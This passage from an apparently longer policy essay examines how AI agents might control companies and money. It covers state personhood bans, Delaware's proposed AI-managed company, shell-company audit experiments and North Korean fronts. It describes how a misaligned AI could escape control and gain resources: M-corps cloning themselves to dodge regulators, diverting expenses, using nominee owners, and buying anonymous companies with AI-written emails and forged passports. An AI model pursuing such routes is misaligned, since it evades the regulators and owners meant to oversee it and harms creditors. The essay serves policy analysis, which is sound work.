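Ohio's House Bill 469 comes closer to addressing the problem. It would prohibit AI systems from serving as corporate officers or directors and make human owners, developers and deployers liable for harm the systems cause, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that supports the bill. AI systems would also be unable to hold title to property. If the bill became law, an Ohio company could not openly put an AI in charge, though it could appoint a human director who always followed the AI's advice.

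Other states may pass similar bans. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Some have failed, including one in Wisconsin that would also have barred AI systems from marrying, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes such bans as premature.

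In *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You*, Yampolskiy (2019) predicted that legislators were unlikely to stop AI systems from becoming legal entities, because doing so would require changing company law in many jurisdictions. He underestimated how willing legislators would be to ban AI personhood, but the states that passed bans did not change company law, so his prediction has held up fairly well for the company-law loophole he had in mind.

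### Companies that copy themselves

Even if an AI can run a company, the state that registered the company can dissolve it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats this power as an existing off-switch. Unlike a human being, who has rights that no state may revoke, a company exists only because a state created it.

In their working paper of November 2026, Hoel and Aguirre describe how an AI might escape that switch. They call companies without humans in charge machine corporations, or M-corps. In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many fake identities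 on a computer network, although M-corps are real companies with the right to sue.

Copying also changes whether breaking the law is profitable. Suppose an illegal scheme earns a company $200,000, and regulators catch one offender in ten and fine it $3 million. The expected fine is $300,000, so a company that can pay it in full would lose money on average. But if the company keeps only $50,000 and passes everything else to its sister companies, regulators can collect at most $50,000. The expected fine falls to $5,000, and the scheme becomes very profitable. Hoel and Aguirre call M-corps "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". People can also use shell companies to limit what regulators can collect, but they risk going to prison.

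Prosecutors would have trouble proving intent as well. For many crimes, they can convict a company only if they show what its employees meant to do. The nearest equivalent in an M-corp is a record of the AI's reasoning. That record could run to millions or billions of documents, some possibly in a form that people cannot read.

The scenario is plausible under company law, but creditors already have stronger tools than the scenario reflects. Courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to put money out of creditors' reach, and can treat a group of sham companies as one. Running thousands of companies also costs money. Delaware has long charged each LLC an annual tax of $300, so a thousand of them would cost $300,000 a year before registered agents' fees. Each company with a bank account would also need a human front, and a group that relied on self-custodied cryptocurrency instead could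 deal only with people who accept cryptocurrency.

Hoel and Aguirre want to require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and answers for what it does. They also propose a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, and suggest that the Financial Action Task Force could update its standards to cut M-corps off from banks. They acknowledge they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one jurisdiction may restrict companies formed in another. The first gap is more serious because a paid figurehead would satisfy both a registrar and a bank.

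California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The rule helps victims if they can find such a defendant, but a founder who has withdrawn from a company and hidden their identity may be impossible to find.

In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel also worries that an AI running an American company could use all of the company's rights, and might campaign for more. American companies have gained many of the rights of people over the centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections.

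### Who owns what an ownerless AI earns

An AI might also end up with no owner and no company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a program that runs a newsletter. It collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. If the record of who owns it disappears, the program keeps running as before.

Suppose an AI program runs a newsletter with 2,000 subscribers who each pay $5 a month in cryptocurrency, and its servers cost $1,000 a month. The program's wallet grows by $9,000 a month. If a memberless company owned the program, the money would belong to the company, which could sue anyone who took it. Without a company, no one has an obvious claim to the money, and the program cannot legally claim it itself.

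Fagan would fill the gap with two old doctrines of property law. One of them, accession, gives a new thing to the owner of the thing it is most closely connected to, so the owner of a cow also owns its calf. If investigators could trace the newsletter to its creator, the creator would own it, and would presumably also own the $108,000 and owe the tax on it. The creator would also own any second program that the newsletter created without instructions, although the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own such a program.

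If the creator is untraceable, Fagan would decide ownership by where the program is stored. He would again apply accession to a program on a server that only one person or firm uses, giving it to that user. For a program on rented cloud servers, which hold many customers' programs, he prefers first possession, the rule that an ownerless thing belongs to whoever takes it first. The owner would be the first party to get decrypted access to the program and take custody of it. If the wallet's key was stored with the code, that party would also gain control of the savings.

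Fagan is mainly concerned with tax. A program that files tax returns for people on low incomes could undercut its competitors if nobody paid tax on its profits, and owners might then give up formal ownership while still benefiting from the service. He proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever takes control of an ownerless program that does harm or is not worth the cost of capturing.

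These rules would make an ownerless AI a target for anyone able to break into it, because its captor would legally own everything it had saved. They would be less effective against a capable AI that encrypted its code and moved between servers. It could keep spending its earnings until somebody broke the encryption, even though it had no legal right to them.

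## Delaware's proposed company managed by an AI agent

Delaware is considering a form of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), in which an AI agent would openly manage money for an owner named on the public register. AICs would at first exist only in a regulatory sandbox, where the state relaxes some rules for a few businesses and supervises them closely.

In July 2025, Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution that gave the state's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft a law, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), came five months late, on 2 June 2026. No legislator had introduced it by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects a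 legislator to introduce it in 2027.

### The member and the manager

Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The member could be a human or a Delaware company, partnership or trust, but only organisations can apply to the sandbox, so a person would first have to set up a company to own the AIC. The agent would run the business without routine human supervision and would have to keep a signed record of every action. In the draft, "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager, but Tennessee's new definition would rule this out.

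Bayern's memberless company could not be an AIC. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change that rule. One AIC cannot be the member of another, so a founder could not make two of them own each other.

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay presented the proposal to the public in July. Nay heads Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software, and co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article on AI-run companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction. The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, also told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file lawsuits.

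Under section 81-702 of Delaware's proposal, only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights. The member owes the company duties of loyalty and care, but the AI agent managing the company could not sue if the member broke them.

### One AIC from application to dissolution

Suppose Harbor LLC, a Delaware company, wants an AI agent to buy and resell used laboratory equipment. Harbor applies to a committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. The Secretary of State chairs the committee and appoints two of its other members. Harbor must describe the risks, a testing plan and the emergency measures that would stop the agent. It must also swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent, although the draft does not require anyone to test that ability.

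Harbor can ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but the agency responsible for each law can refuse. Consumer protection and criminal law always apply. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and nobody can appeal its decision. At this stage Harbor still has all the money, and a rejection would stop the project.

If the committee approves, Harbor forms the AIC and contributes $400,000 in cash. The Secretary of State sets the minimum capital, and the draft gives no figure, so this example assumes $250,000. The AIC must have at least that much in cash or short-term securities, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. Harbor's contribution now belongs to the AIC and the agent decides how to spend it, but Harbor can retrain the agent or dissolve the company at any time.

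In practice, the AIC would need a bank account, because the definition of cash covers currency and bank deposits but does not mention cryptocurrency. It could pass a bank's identity checks more easily than a memberless company, since Harbor can name a human representative. The draft prohibits an AIC from being a bank and does not require any bank to accept one as a customer.

The agent then finds a buyer, a hospital group that needs freezers. Before dealing with the hospital, it must disclose:

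- Harbor's name, contact details and registration number
- the protection from liability that Harbor and the AIC have
- that Delaware does not endorse the business
- when the test will end, and that it may end sooner
- where to complain
- that any dispute will go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court

The hospital can decline. If a court read the draft literally, a private individual could not buy the freezers, because an AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", and the definition of that word excludes individuals. This may be a drafting mistake.

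The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, objects that a court cannot tell from the duties to hold capital, keep a log and make disclosures whether a particular contract binds the company. The objection is only partly right, because the draft makes the manager the AIC's legal agent, and ordinary agency law covers what the draft leaves out. But a buyer could still have trouble enforcing a contract that fell outside the AIC's stated purpose, because the draft treats outsiders as knowing everything in the public filings.

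In its first year the AIC earns $200,000. Either Harbor or the agent may decide to pay this out, as long as enough capital remains, but the payment can go only to Harbor. Harbor takes the $200,000, which leaves $400,000 in the company.

Then the freezers fail and ruin samples worth $900,000. The agent had told the hospital that the freezers had passed a temperature test, although its own files showed that they had failed. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent and the AIC knew whatever the agent had stored or could work out. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. The hospital's lawyers would therefore not have to search for proof of intent, a problem that worries Hoel and Aguirre. The presumption does not extend to Harbor, which is liable for fraud only if Harbor itself used the AIC to commit it.

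It is unclear who would pay for the damage, because two clauses conflict and a court would have to reconcile them. Under one, only the AIC owes the debt, so the hospital would get about $400,000 and lose $500,000, while Harbor would keep the profit it took out earlier. The other requires Harbor, as the member, to add money whenever the AIC falls below its capital requirement, and lets creditors enforce this. With $900,000 of liabilities and a $250,000 minimum, the AIC needs more than $1.15 million, so Harbor would owe about $750,000. Read literally, this clause would make Harbor cover almost any loss, which would defeat the purpose of limited liability.

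Even the stricter reading might not help the hospital. Harbor had to show that it was well funded when it applied, but no clause requires it to stay well funded. If Harbor's own owners have since taken its money out, its limited liability normally protects them.

The hospital complains to the Secretary of State, who can immediately suspend the test and order the AIC dissolved if she has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Harbor can appeal only to the committee she chairs. The hospital and the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company.

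None of these orders would automatically freeze the bank account. Harbor is supposed to terminate the agent, collect the assets, pay the creditors and keep whatever is left. If the agent still had the account's password and started sending money abroad, Harbor would have to lock it out, or the bank would have to stop the payments. The state's power to end an AIC therefore depends heavily on the member's technical control over the agent.

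If nothing had gone wrong, Harbor would have had 24 months from registration to finish the test. The whole programme lasts 30 months, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law.

### Norm Ai, secrecy and Congress

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) criticises the proposal because the official who would run the programme promoted it together with the founder of Norm Ai, a company that helped design it. Fortune published Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's article (2026) on 13 July under the headline *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. By the next day the headline no longer mentioned Norm Ai, though the text still described a public-private partnership led by the firm.

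Norm Ai's part in writing the bill is uncertain. The Innovation Attorney says the statute was drafted with the firm, while Spotlight Delaware names only Zeberkiewicz as principal drafter and found it unclear whether any large company had asked for the bill. Norm Ai has a conflict of interest in either case, because AICs would need to log what their agents do and show that they follow the law, which is close to what the firm sells. The Secretary of State also has a conflict, having publicly argued that the form should succeed, because the office would help to choose the participants, set their capital and judge their conduct.

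Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of entity would be a "huge benefit". But each AIC would pay only $1,000 a year in tax, so the state would need about 20,000 of them to raise that income by one percent. A small pilot could not achieve this, so the revenue argument makes sense only if AICs become common afterward. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move them out of the sandbox and into ordinary law if the test goes well.

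The public would learn little about how the test was going. The register would show each AIC's name, member and purpose, but the draft exempts the records that participants give to the Secretary of State or the committee, including their periodic reports, from Delaware's public records law. Other government agencies could see these records, and the committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Outsiders would still depend on the programme's organisers for most of the evidence about whether it had worked.

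On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer demanding documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer was concerned that owners and investors could escape liability for harm, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states do with AI. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed too generous and poorly justified. Meyer's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing Comer's letter, and no fuller reply appears to be public.

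In April, Governor Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox after the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. The bill would create a tax, so it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### Thin capital and shared models

In a November 2026 paper, whose abstract is on Legal Theory Blog, Claudio Zucca gives reasons to doubt that capital rules like Delaware's would work on a large scale. One reason is that a capital requirement for each entity does little when an owner can easily split a risky business among many entities. A firm with $5 million can pay in full for an accident that costs $2 million. If it had divided the same business and money among 50 AICs, each would have $100,000, enough to meet a minimum of that amount. If one of them then caused the accident, the firm would lose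 only $100,000 and the victims would bear the other $1.9 million.

In the sandbox, the committee could refuse an applicant who tried this. Outside the sandbox, the tax on 50 AICs would be $50,000 a year, much less than the $1.9 million in damages avoided.

Zucca's other concern is that many AI entities run on the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure every year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year, which an insurer can plan for. If a single defect in the shared model causes them, there may be no failures for decades and then 1,000 at once. Only the model's developer can do much to prevent this, but under current law it would bear a small fraction of the harm.

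The paper compares the developer to a bank that bundles loans and sells them to investors. The bank has less reason to check the borrowers once investors bear the losses, so regulators make it keep at least 5 percent of the risk. According to Zucca, an AI developer would have to keep nearly all the losses that the companies using its model could not pay. If outsiders could not observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear all the harm caused by defects in its model.

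Tightening the usual capital rules would not solve this. European insurers, for example, must have enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared defect that occurs once in 300 years falls outside that standard, so preventing it would not lower a company's required capital, and the company would gain almost nothing. Zucca proposes combining the liabilities of all entities under common control and making developers liable for defects in their models, with capital set aside to pay.

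The Delaware draft does neither, though it does not protect developers from ordinary lawsuits. Zucca is writing about accidents, but a misaligned model that managed 1,000 AICs could also direct all their money towards the same goal, while each member and each bank saw only one small company.

### How much easier it would be for an AI to get rich

The AIC would let an AI agent lawfully control a company's money and make its contracts without using a false name or relying on a doubtful reading of LLC law. The agent would still own nothing, and the profits would go to a member that could replace the agent at any time.

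However, profits are only part of the money that passes through a company. An AIC with sales of $10 million and a profit of $500,000 pays $9.5 million to suppliers, contractors and other recipients, most of whom the agent chooses. A misaligned agent could rent more computing power than the business needed, or overpay a supplier that was useful to the agent, and record both as ordinary expenses. The member is entitled to read those records, but the draft does not require the member to do so.

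An AI that wanted to hide would do better with an ordinary LLC and a compliant human owner, the arrangement LoPucki described. Such a company doesn't have to satisfy a committee, tell customers that software runs it or hold a minimum amount of capital. The AIC probably matters more for its effect on honest owners. Someone who uses an AI agent in their own business risks being liable for what it does, while a member of a well-funded AIC mostly would not be liable. This would give owners a reason to hand over more money and decisions to the agent.

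The draft also leaves room for a nominee owner who follows the AI agent's instructions. The member can be a Delaware LLC, and the nominee could be that LLC's registered owner. The AI would then control the profits as well as the business. Applicants must disclose their key personnel's criminal convictions and name a human contact. The committee may ask who ultimately owns the applicant, but the draft does not require the application form to include that question.

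## Experiments on how easily anonymous companies can be bought

An AI that wanted to avoid the scrutiny of Delaware's sandbox could try to buy an ordinary shell company, which has no real business of its own. Company service providers sell them, usually for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Some providers are law firms or accountants, and others specialize in company services. Financial Action Task Force standards require someone to find out who really owns each company, and in practice the provider mostly does this. Since 2009, political scientists have written to providers asking for a company, to test whether they check who the real owner is.

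Jason Sharman ran the first test alone, approaching 54 shell company providers in 22 countries (*Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, 2010). Of the 45 that sent a usable reply, 17 offered a company without asking for proof of identity. Only five of those 17 would also arrange a bank account for the company without a certified identity document.

Sharman also completed a few of the purchases. One of the five largest American banks opened an account for his Nevada company after seeing an uncertified scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address. For a Seychelles company, a bank in Cyprus wanted a certified passport copy, a bank reference, a utility bill and a long questionnaire. A third bank, which claimed to have a Somali licence, accepted his transfers but never let him withdraw any money. An AI that dealt with the least careful sellers would also risk losing its money to them.

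### Global Shell Games

Sharman then joined Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson in a much larger experiment, *Global Shell Games*, which became a book in 2014. Around 2010 and 2011, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. In most of the emails, the consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

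The researchers called a reply compliant if the firm wanted a certified copy of a photo identity document, usually a passport. They called it partly compliant if an uncertified copy was enough, and non-compliant if the firm would form the company with no identification. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) count 7,146 approaches, of which 4,365 got no answer and 747 got a refusal. Firms asked for some form of identity document in 1,418 cases and offered a company without one in the remaining 616, which is about 9 percent of all approaches and 22 percent of those that got a reply.

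"Non-compliant" here means that a firm departed from the international standard, not necessarily that it broke the law, because some countries, including the United States, had never legally required providers to follow this part of the standard.

The researchers also varied the emails at random. In the baseline emails, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption. In others, the consultant came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement, or came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the IRS, the American tax authority, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The table uses figures from Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary for a network of researchers who run such experiments.

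| Email | No-ID offers outside the US | No reply outside the US | No-ID offers in the US | No reply in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 8.7% | 44.9% | 11.1% | 72.6% |
| Corruption signal | 8.9% | 53.6% | 10.1% | 78.2% |
| Terrorism signal | 5.4% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 82.2% |
| Mentions the international rules | 9.0% | 48.6% | 9.8% | 76.0% |
| Mentions the IRS | not tried | not tried | 7.6% | 79.9% |
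| Offers to pay extra | 6.0% | 49.9% | not tried | not tried |

Customers who looked corrupt got a company without identification about as often as those who looked harmless. Reminding firms of the international rules also made little difference. Customers who looked like terrorist financiers clearly did worse, mainly because more firms did not reply. The firms that did reply were no more likely to ask for a certified passport copy. Even so, such a customer would have needed about 18 emails on average to get an anonymous company outside the United States, compared with about 12 for the low-risk customer. Customers who offered to pay extra received fewer offers without identification, so an AI with a large budget would have had no obvious advantage at this stage over one with a small budget.

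### Rich countries and tax havens

Providers in places known for secrecy followed the rules better than providers in rich countries. Findley and colleagues calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, more than 25 firms in offshore financial centres before one offered a company without requiring identification. The figure was 12 in developing countries and only about 10 in members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States did especially badly.

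American firms mostly ignored the emails, probably because many serve only domestic customers. But of the 660 replies from American firms, 274 (more than 40 percent) offered a company without identification. Providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were particularly lax about identification. In Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016), Sharman describes how a journalist from the American broadcaster NPR repeated the comparison in 2012 by setting up one company in Belize and another in Delaware. The Belize firm checked the customer's identity, while the Delaware firm asked no questions.

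The likely reason is that, during the 2000s, large countries and international organisations pushed small offshore centres to tighten their rules, while the large countries did less about their own company formation businesses. Findley and colleagues compared the experiment's results with a database of financial secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions. By 2010, many offshore centres had stricter laws than most large economies, and places with stricter laws tended to have more careful providers. They call this relationship relatively strong, but the laws accounted for only 17 percent of the variation in how providers behaved. The United States was the most important exception, because its providers did much worse than expected from its laws.

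An anonymous company from Delaware or Britain would therefore probably be easier for an AI to get than one from an offshore tax haven, and it would look more respectable to suppliers and banks.

### Ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with just over 5,400 approaches. The results had hardly changed, even though governments had tightened the rules in the meantime and the Panama Papers, a leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, had made shell companies a public scandal.

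| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identity document required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified copy accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

(The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.)

The only encouraging change was a rise in refusals. Firms asked for certified documents less often, and they offered to sell companies without asking for identification slightly more often. The average number of approaches needed to get such an offer fell from 11 to 10. Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into differences this small. Their second search for providers was more thorough, and some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, had left the business, so the two samples aren't strictly comparable. Still, they found no large improvement, which would have been visible despite these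 differences between the samples.

### Asking banks for accounts

Findley, Nielson and Sharman next tested banks. For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), they set up a dozen real companies in places with very different reputations, including New Zealand, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. Because lying to a bank can be a crime, they no longer used invented consultants. Research assistants wrote under their own names and told the truth about the companies, but did not mention the experiment. They sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks, asking for a company account and a list of the documents required.

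The banks answered 3,532 of these emails, or 23 percent. A missing reply is not good evidence that a bank was being vigilant, because about three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless enquiry that the team sent beforehand. When the researchers tried to telephone 95 of the banks that had not replied, they could not reach most of them on the numbers listed on the banks' own websites.

Under the international rules, banks should examine risky customers more closely than safe ones. Banks mostly did not react strongly to risk, although the 116 scholars of international political economy whom the researchers asked to predict the results had expected them to. The companies' stated turnover, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference either. Banks did refuse more often when the customer had links to Pakistan or wrote that the owner would not reveal his identity.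 But they either accepted these customers on their usual terms or turned them away, rather than asking for more proof.

The researchers think this is because bank employees follow standard scripts and checklists, which leave little room for judging the particular customer. If they are right, an AI would not need a plausible history or a good reputation as long as its documents matched the list, but it could not persuade the bank to overlook a missing passport by promising a lot of business.

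Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe their final results differently in two places. Their summary of the published article, *Banking bad?* (2024), says the rules "don't work". Their abstract for the underlying data, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, calls banks "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. The second description is fairer, given the refusals. The experiment measured what banks wrote in reply to an enquiry, so it doesn't show how many accounts the companies could have opened.

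In the 2021 paper, banks did not insist on the owner's identity documents in about a third of the replies that requested any. This is the paper's most useful finding for a customer with something to hide, because the passport of the representative who had written the email would have been enough. Such a bank would know that a real person had applied, but not whether that person owned the company or worked for its owner.

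### Registers of owners and their rollback

If providers and banks ask too few questions, governments can require companies to report their beneficial owners to an official register. The United States tried this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed at the start of 2021. The reporting requirement began in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, which had to report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

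*FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that several courts blocked the duty to report owners to the register in late 2024 and early 2025, and that FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States in March 2025. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. In its press release, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Treasury describes the change as relief for "millions of law-abiding business owners" and denies that it weakens national security.

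Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, reports that only about 28,000 foreign companies still have to file, less than 0.1 percent of the original number. FinCEN also plans to delete about 15 million existing reports by February 2027. On 27 October 2026, 21 states sued to stop it. They argue that an agency cannot repeal an act of Congress by exempting nearly everyone from it, and that the Act requires FinCEN to keep the reports for at least five years after a company ends.

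The Act would have caused trouble for Bayern's memberless company, because FinCEN expected every company to name at least one human who controlled it. An ordinary Delaware LLC no longer has to do so, and Delaware's public register does not list an LLC's members. The proposed AIC would therefore disclose more about its owner than its competitors. But the Act was never a strong barrier to people willing to lie, since FinCEN did not routinely verify reports. American banks must still ask for a company's beneficial owners when it opens an account. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN has to revise that requirement too, though the agency has called collecting owners' details at account opening an important control.

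Britain has had a public register of company owners since 2016, and for years it accepted almost anything. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr XXXXXX and for a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". In November 2025 Britain began to require new company directors to verify their identity, and gave existing directors and owners a year to do the same. If the checks can detect forged documents and faces, they should get rid of imaginary people, including any that an AI made up, but they will not expose a real person who lends their name to somebody else.

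A 2018 EU directive opened registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that provision down as too great an intrusion on privacy. Several countries then closed their registers to the public, though public authorities kept their access throughout. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering, and countries had until July 2026 to put this into national law. In ACAMS Today, Knobel cites the 2025 Financial Secrecy Index, which found that only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions it covers had public registers. Knobel concludes that companies without any human behind them may already exist unnoticed.

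### What an AI could get by email

The experiments are unusually relevant to AI because the researchers contacted providers only in writing, so the providers never saw or heard the customer. The consultants in *Global Shell Games* were invented, so a firm that offered one of them a company would presumably have offered one to a persona invented by an AI. Current language models can easily write such emails and send many of them. If one email in ten succeeds and the firms decide independently, 25 emails give a 93 percent chance of at least one offer. A rule that nine firms in ten follow, or appear to follow by not answering, is therefore a weak barrier against a customer who is willing to email many firms.

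The offers could overstate what an AI would get. The invented consultants did not pay for companies or sign anything, and a firm that asked for no documents in its first emails might have asked for them later. The AI would also need a way to pay that the firm accepts.

They could also understate it, because the researchers counted a request for an uncertified passport scan as partial compliance, and an AI could send a forged one. About 19 percent of all approaches in both rounds went to firms that asked for either an uncertified copy or nothing at all. Forgery has become easier since the second round ended, because image generators can now produce a convincing passport cheaply, but some firms have presumably responded with live video or other checks, so the rate today could be higher or lower.

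Even without a bank account, the company could own property and hold cryptocurrency, but it could not receive a bank transfer or pay a supplier who wanted one. In Sharman's early test, 12 of the 17 providers that would form an anonymous company wanted certified identification before they would arrange an account, which suggests that an anonymous account is harder to get than an anonymous company. That test was tiny and predated the 2018 American rule on companies' beneficial owners, which probably made anonymous accounts harder to get in the United States. The later bank experiment does not settle how hard they are to get, because real people with real passports were behind its companies.

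To keep AI systems from obtaining companies in the first place, Knobel, like Hoel and Aguirre, wants every company to have at least one accountable human. He adds that this person should prove their identity face to face when the company is formed and whenever it changes hands. Until there is a reliable way to tell real videos from generated ones, he would suspend online company formation, which EU law requires member states to offer for at least some private companies. His proposal would be a serious obstacle for an AI working alone, but, like Hoel and Aguirre's, it could be evaded by paying a figurehead, who could show a passport in person.

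## North Korea's remote workers and the people who front for them

North Korea has for years paid people to lend it their names, homes and bank accounts. Sanctions cut its government off from most of the world's financial system, and the United Nations gave member states until the end of 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money on their territory. The government gets around this by having programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's identities. The employer believes it is paying an ordinary worker, but most of the salary goes to the state. An AI agent could be in much the same position, able to do the work but needing somebody else's name and account to get paid.

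### How much the scheme earns

*The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, has the most detailed estimates. Eleven governments run the team, which took over the work of a UN expert panel after Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2024. The team estimates that the remote workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. It estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 workers were abroad in early 2025, most of them in China, and another 450 to 1,200 were in North Korea. In 2023 the UN panel had estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad.

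The top earnings figure is hard to reconcile with the team's own head count. Managers expect each worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month. At that rate, 3,200 workers, the team's highest count, would earn $384 million a year. Reaching $800 million would take more workers than the team counted, or many who earn far above the quota. Some reportedly bring in $100,000 a month. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, from March 2026, nevertheless uses the figure of nearly $800 million. Fortune reports a much lower FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion over five years. A few hundred million dollars a year is probably the safest estimate.

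### Christina Chapman

The best-documented helper is Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona. Between 2020 and 2023 she kept laptops at her home that American companies had sent to their new employees, so that the companies would think the employees lived in the United States. Prosecutors call this a laptop farm. Some of the employees' wages went into her bank accounts, and she sent the money on.

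According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced the Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison. The judge also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 meant for the North Koreans and to pay a judgment of $176,850. The second sum was what she had charged for her help (Fortune, 2025), and it equals about 1 percent of the proceeds.

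### The prosecutions of 2026

Courts sentenced more facilitators in 2026. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men, one of them a serving soldier, who let workers apply for jobs in their names. In April, a judge in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who had set up shell companies whose accounts received millions of dollars from more than 100 employers (Justice Department, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*). In May, the department announced the sentences of Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months (*Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*).

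| Helpers | Money the scheme brought in | Helpers' pay | Share | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | over $17 million | $176,850 | 1% | 102 months |
| Wang, Wang and four others | over $5 million | nearly $700,000 | 14% | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
| Prince | over $943,000 | $89,000 | 9% | 18 months |
| Knoot | over $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% | 18 months |
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | about $1.28 million | at least $59,347 | 5% | 12 months for Travis, the soldier |

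Together, these helpers received about 4 percent of the money. Fronts actually cost somewhat more, because the table leaves out people such as identity brokers. It also leaves out the pay of another American whom prosecutors have charged in Prince's case.

Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that the raids continued in September, when investigators searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors also charged two more Americans with helping North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies.

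### What a front costs

The most visible cost of using a front is pay, which depends on what the front does. People who only stored laptops or lent their names were paid little. Fronts in Japan who dealt with the customers kept far more, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. In a 2020 case, the front sold about $714,000 of app development and passed on only 30 percent. In a 2024 case, the suspects received about $400,000 for software and sent three-quarters of it abroad. Some of what they kept may have covered other expenses, but a front whom customers trust is also harder to replace than one who only stores laptops.

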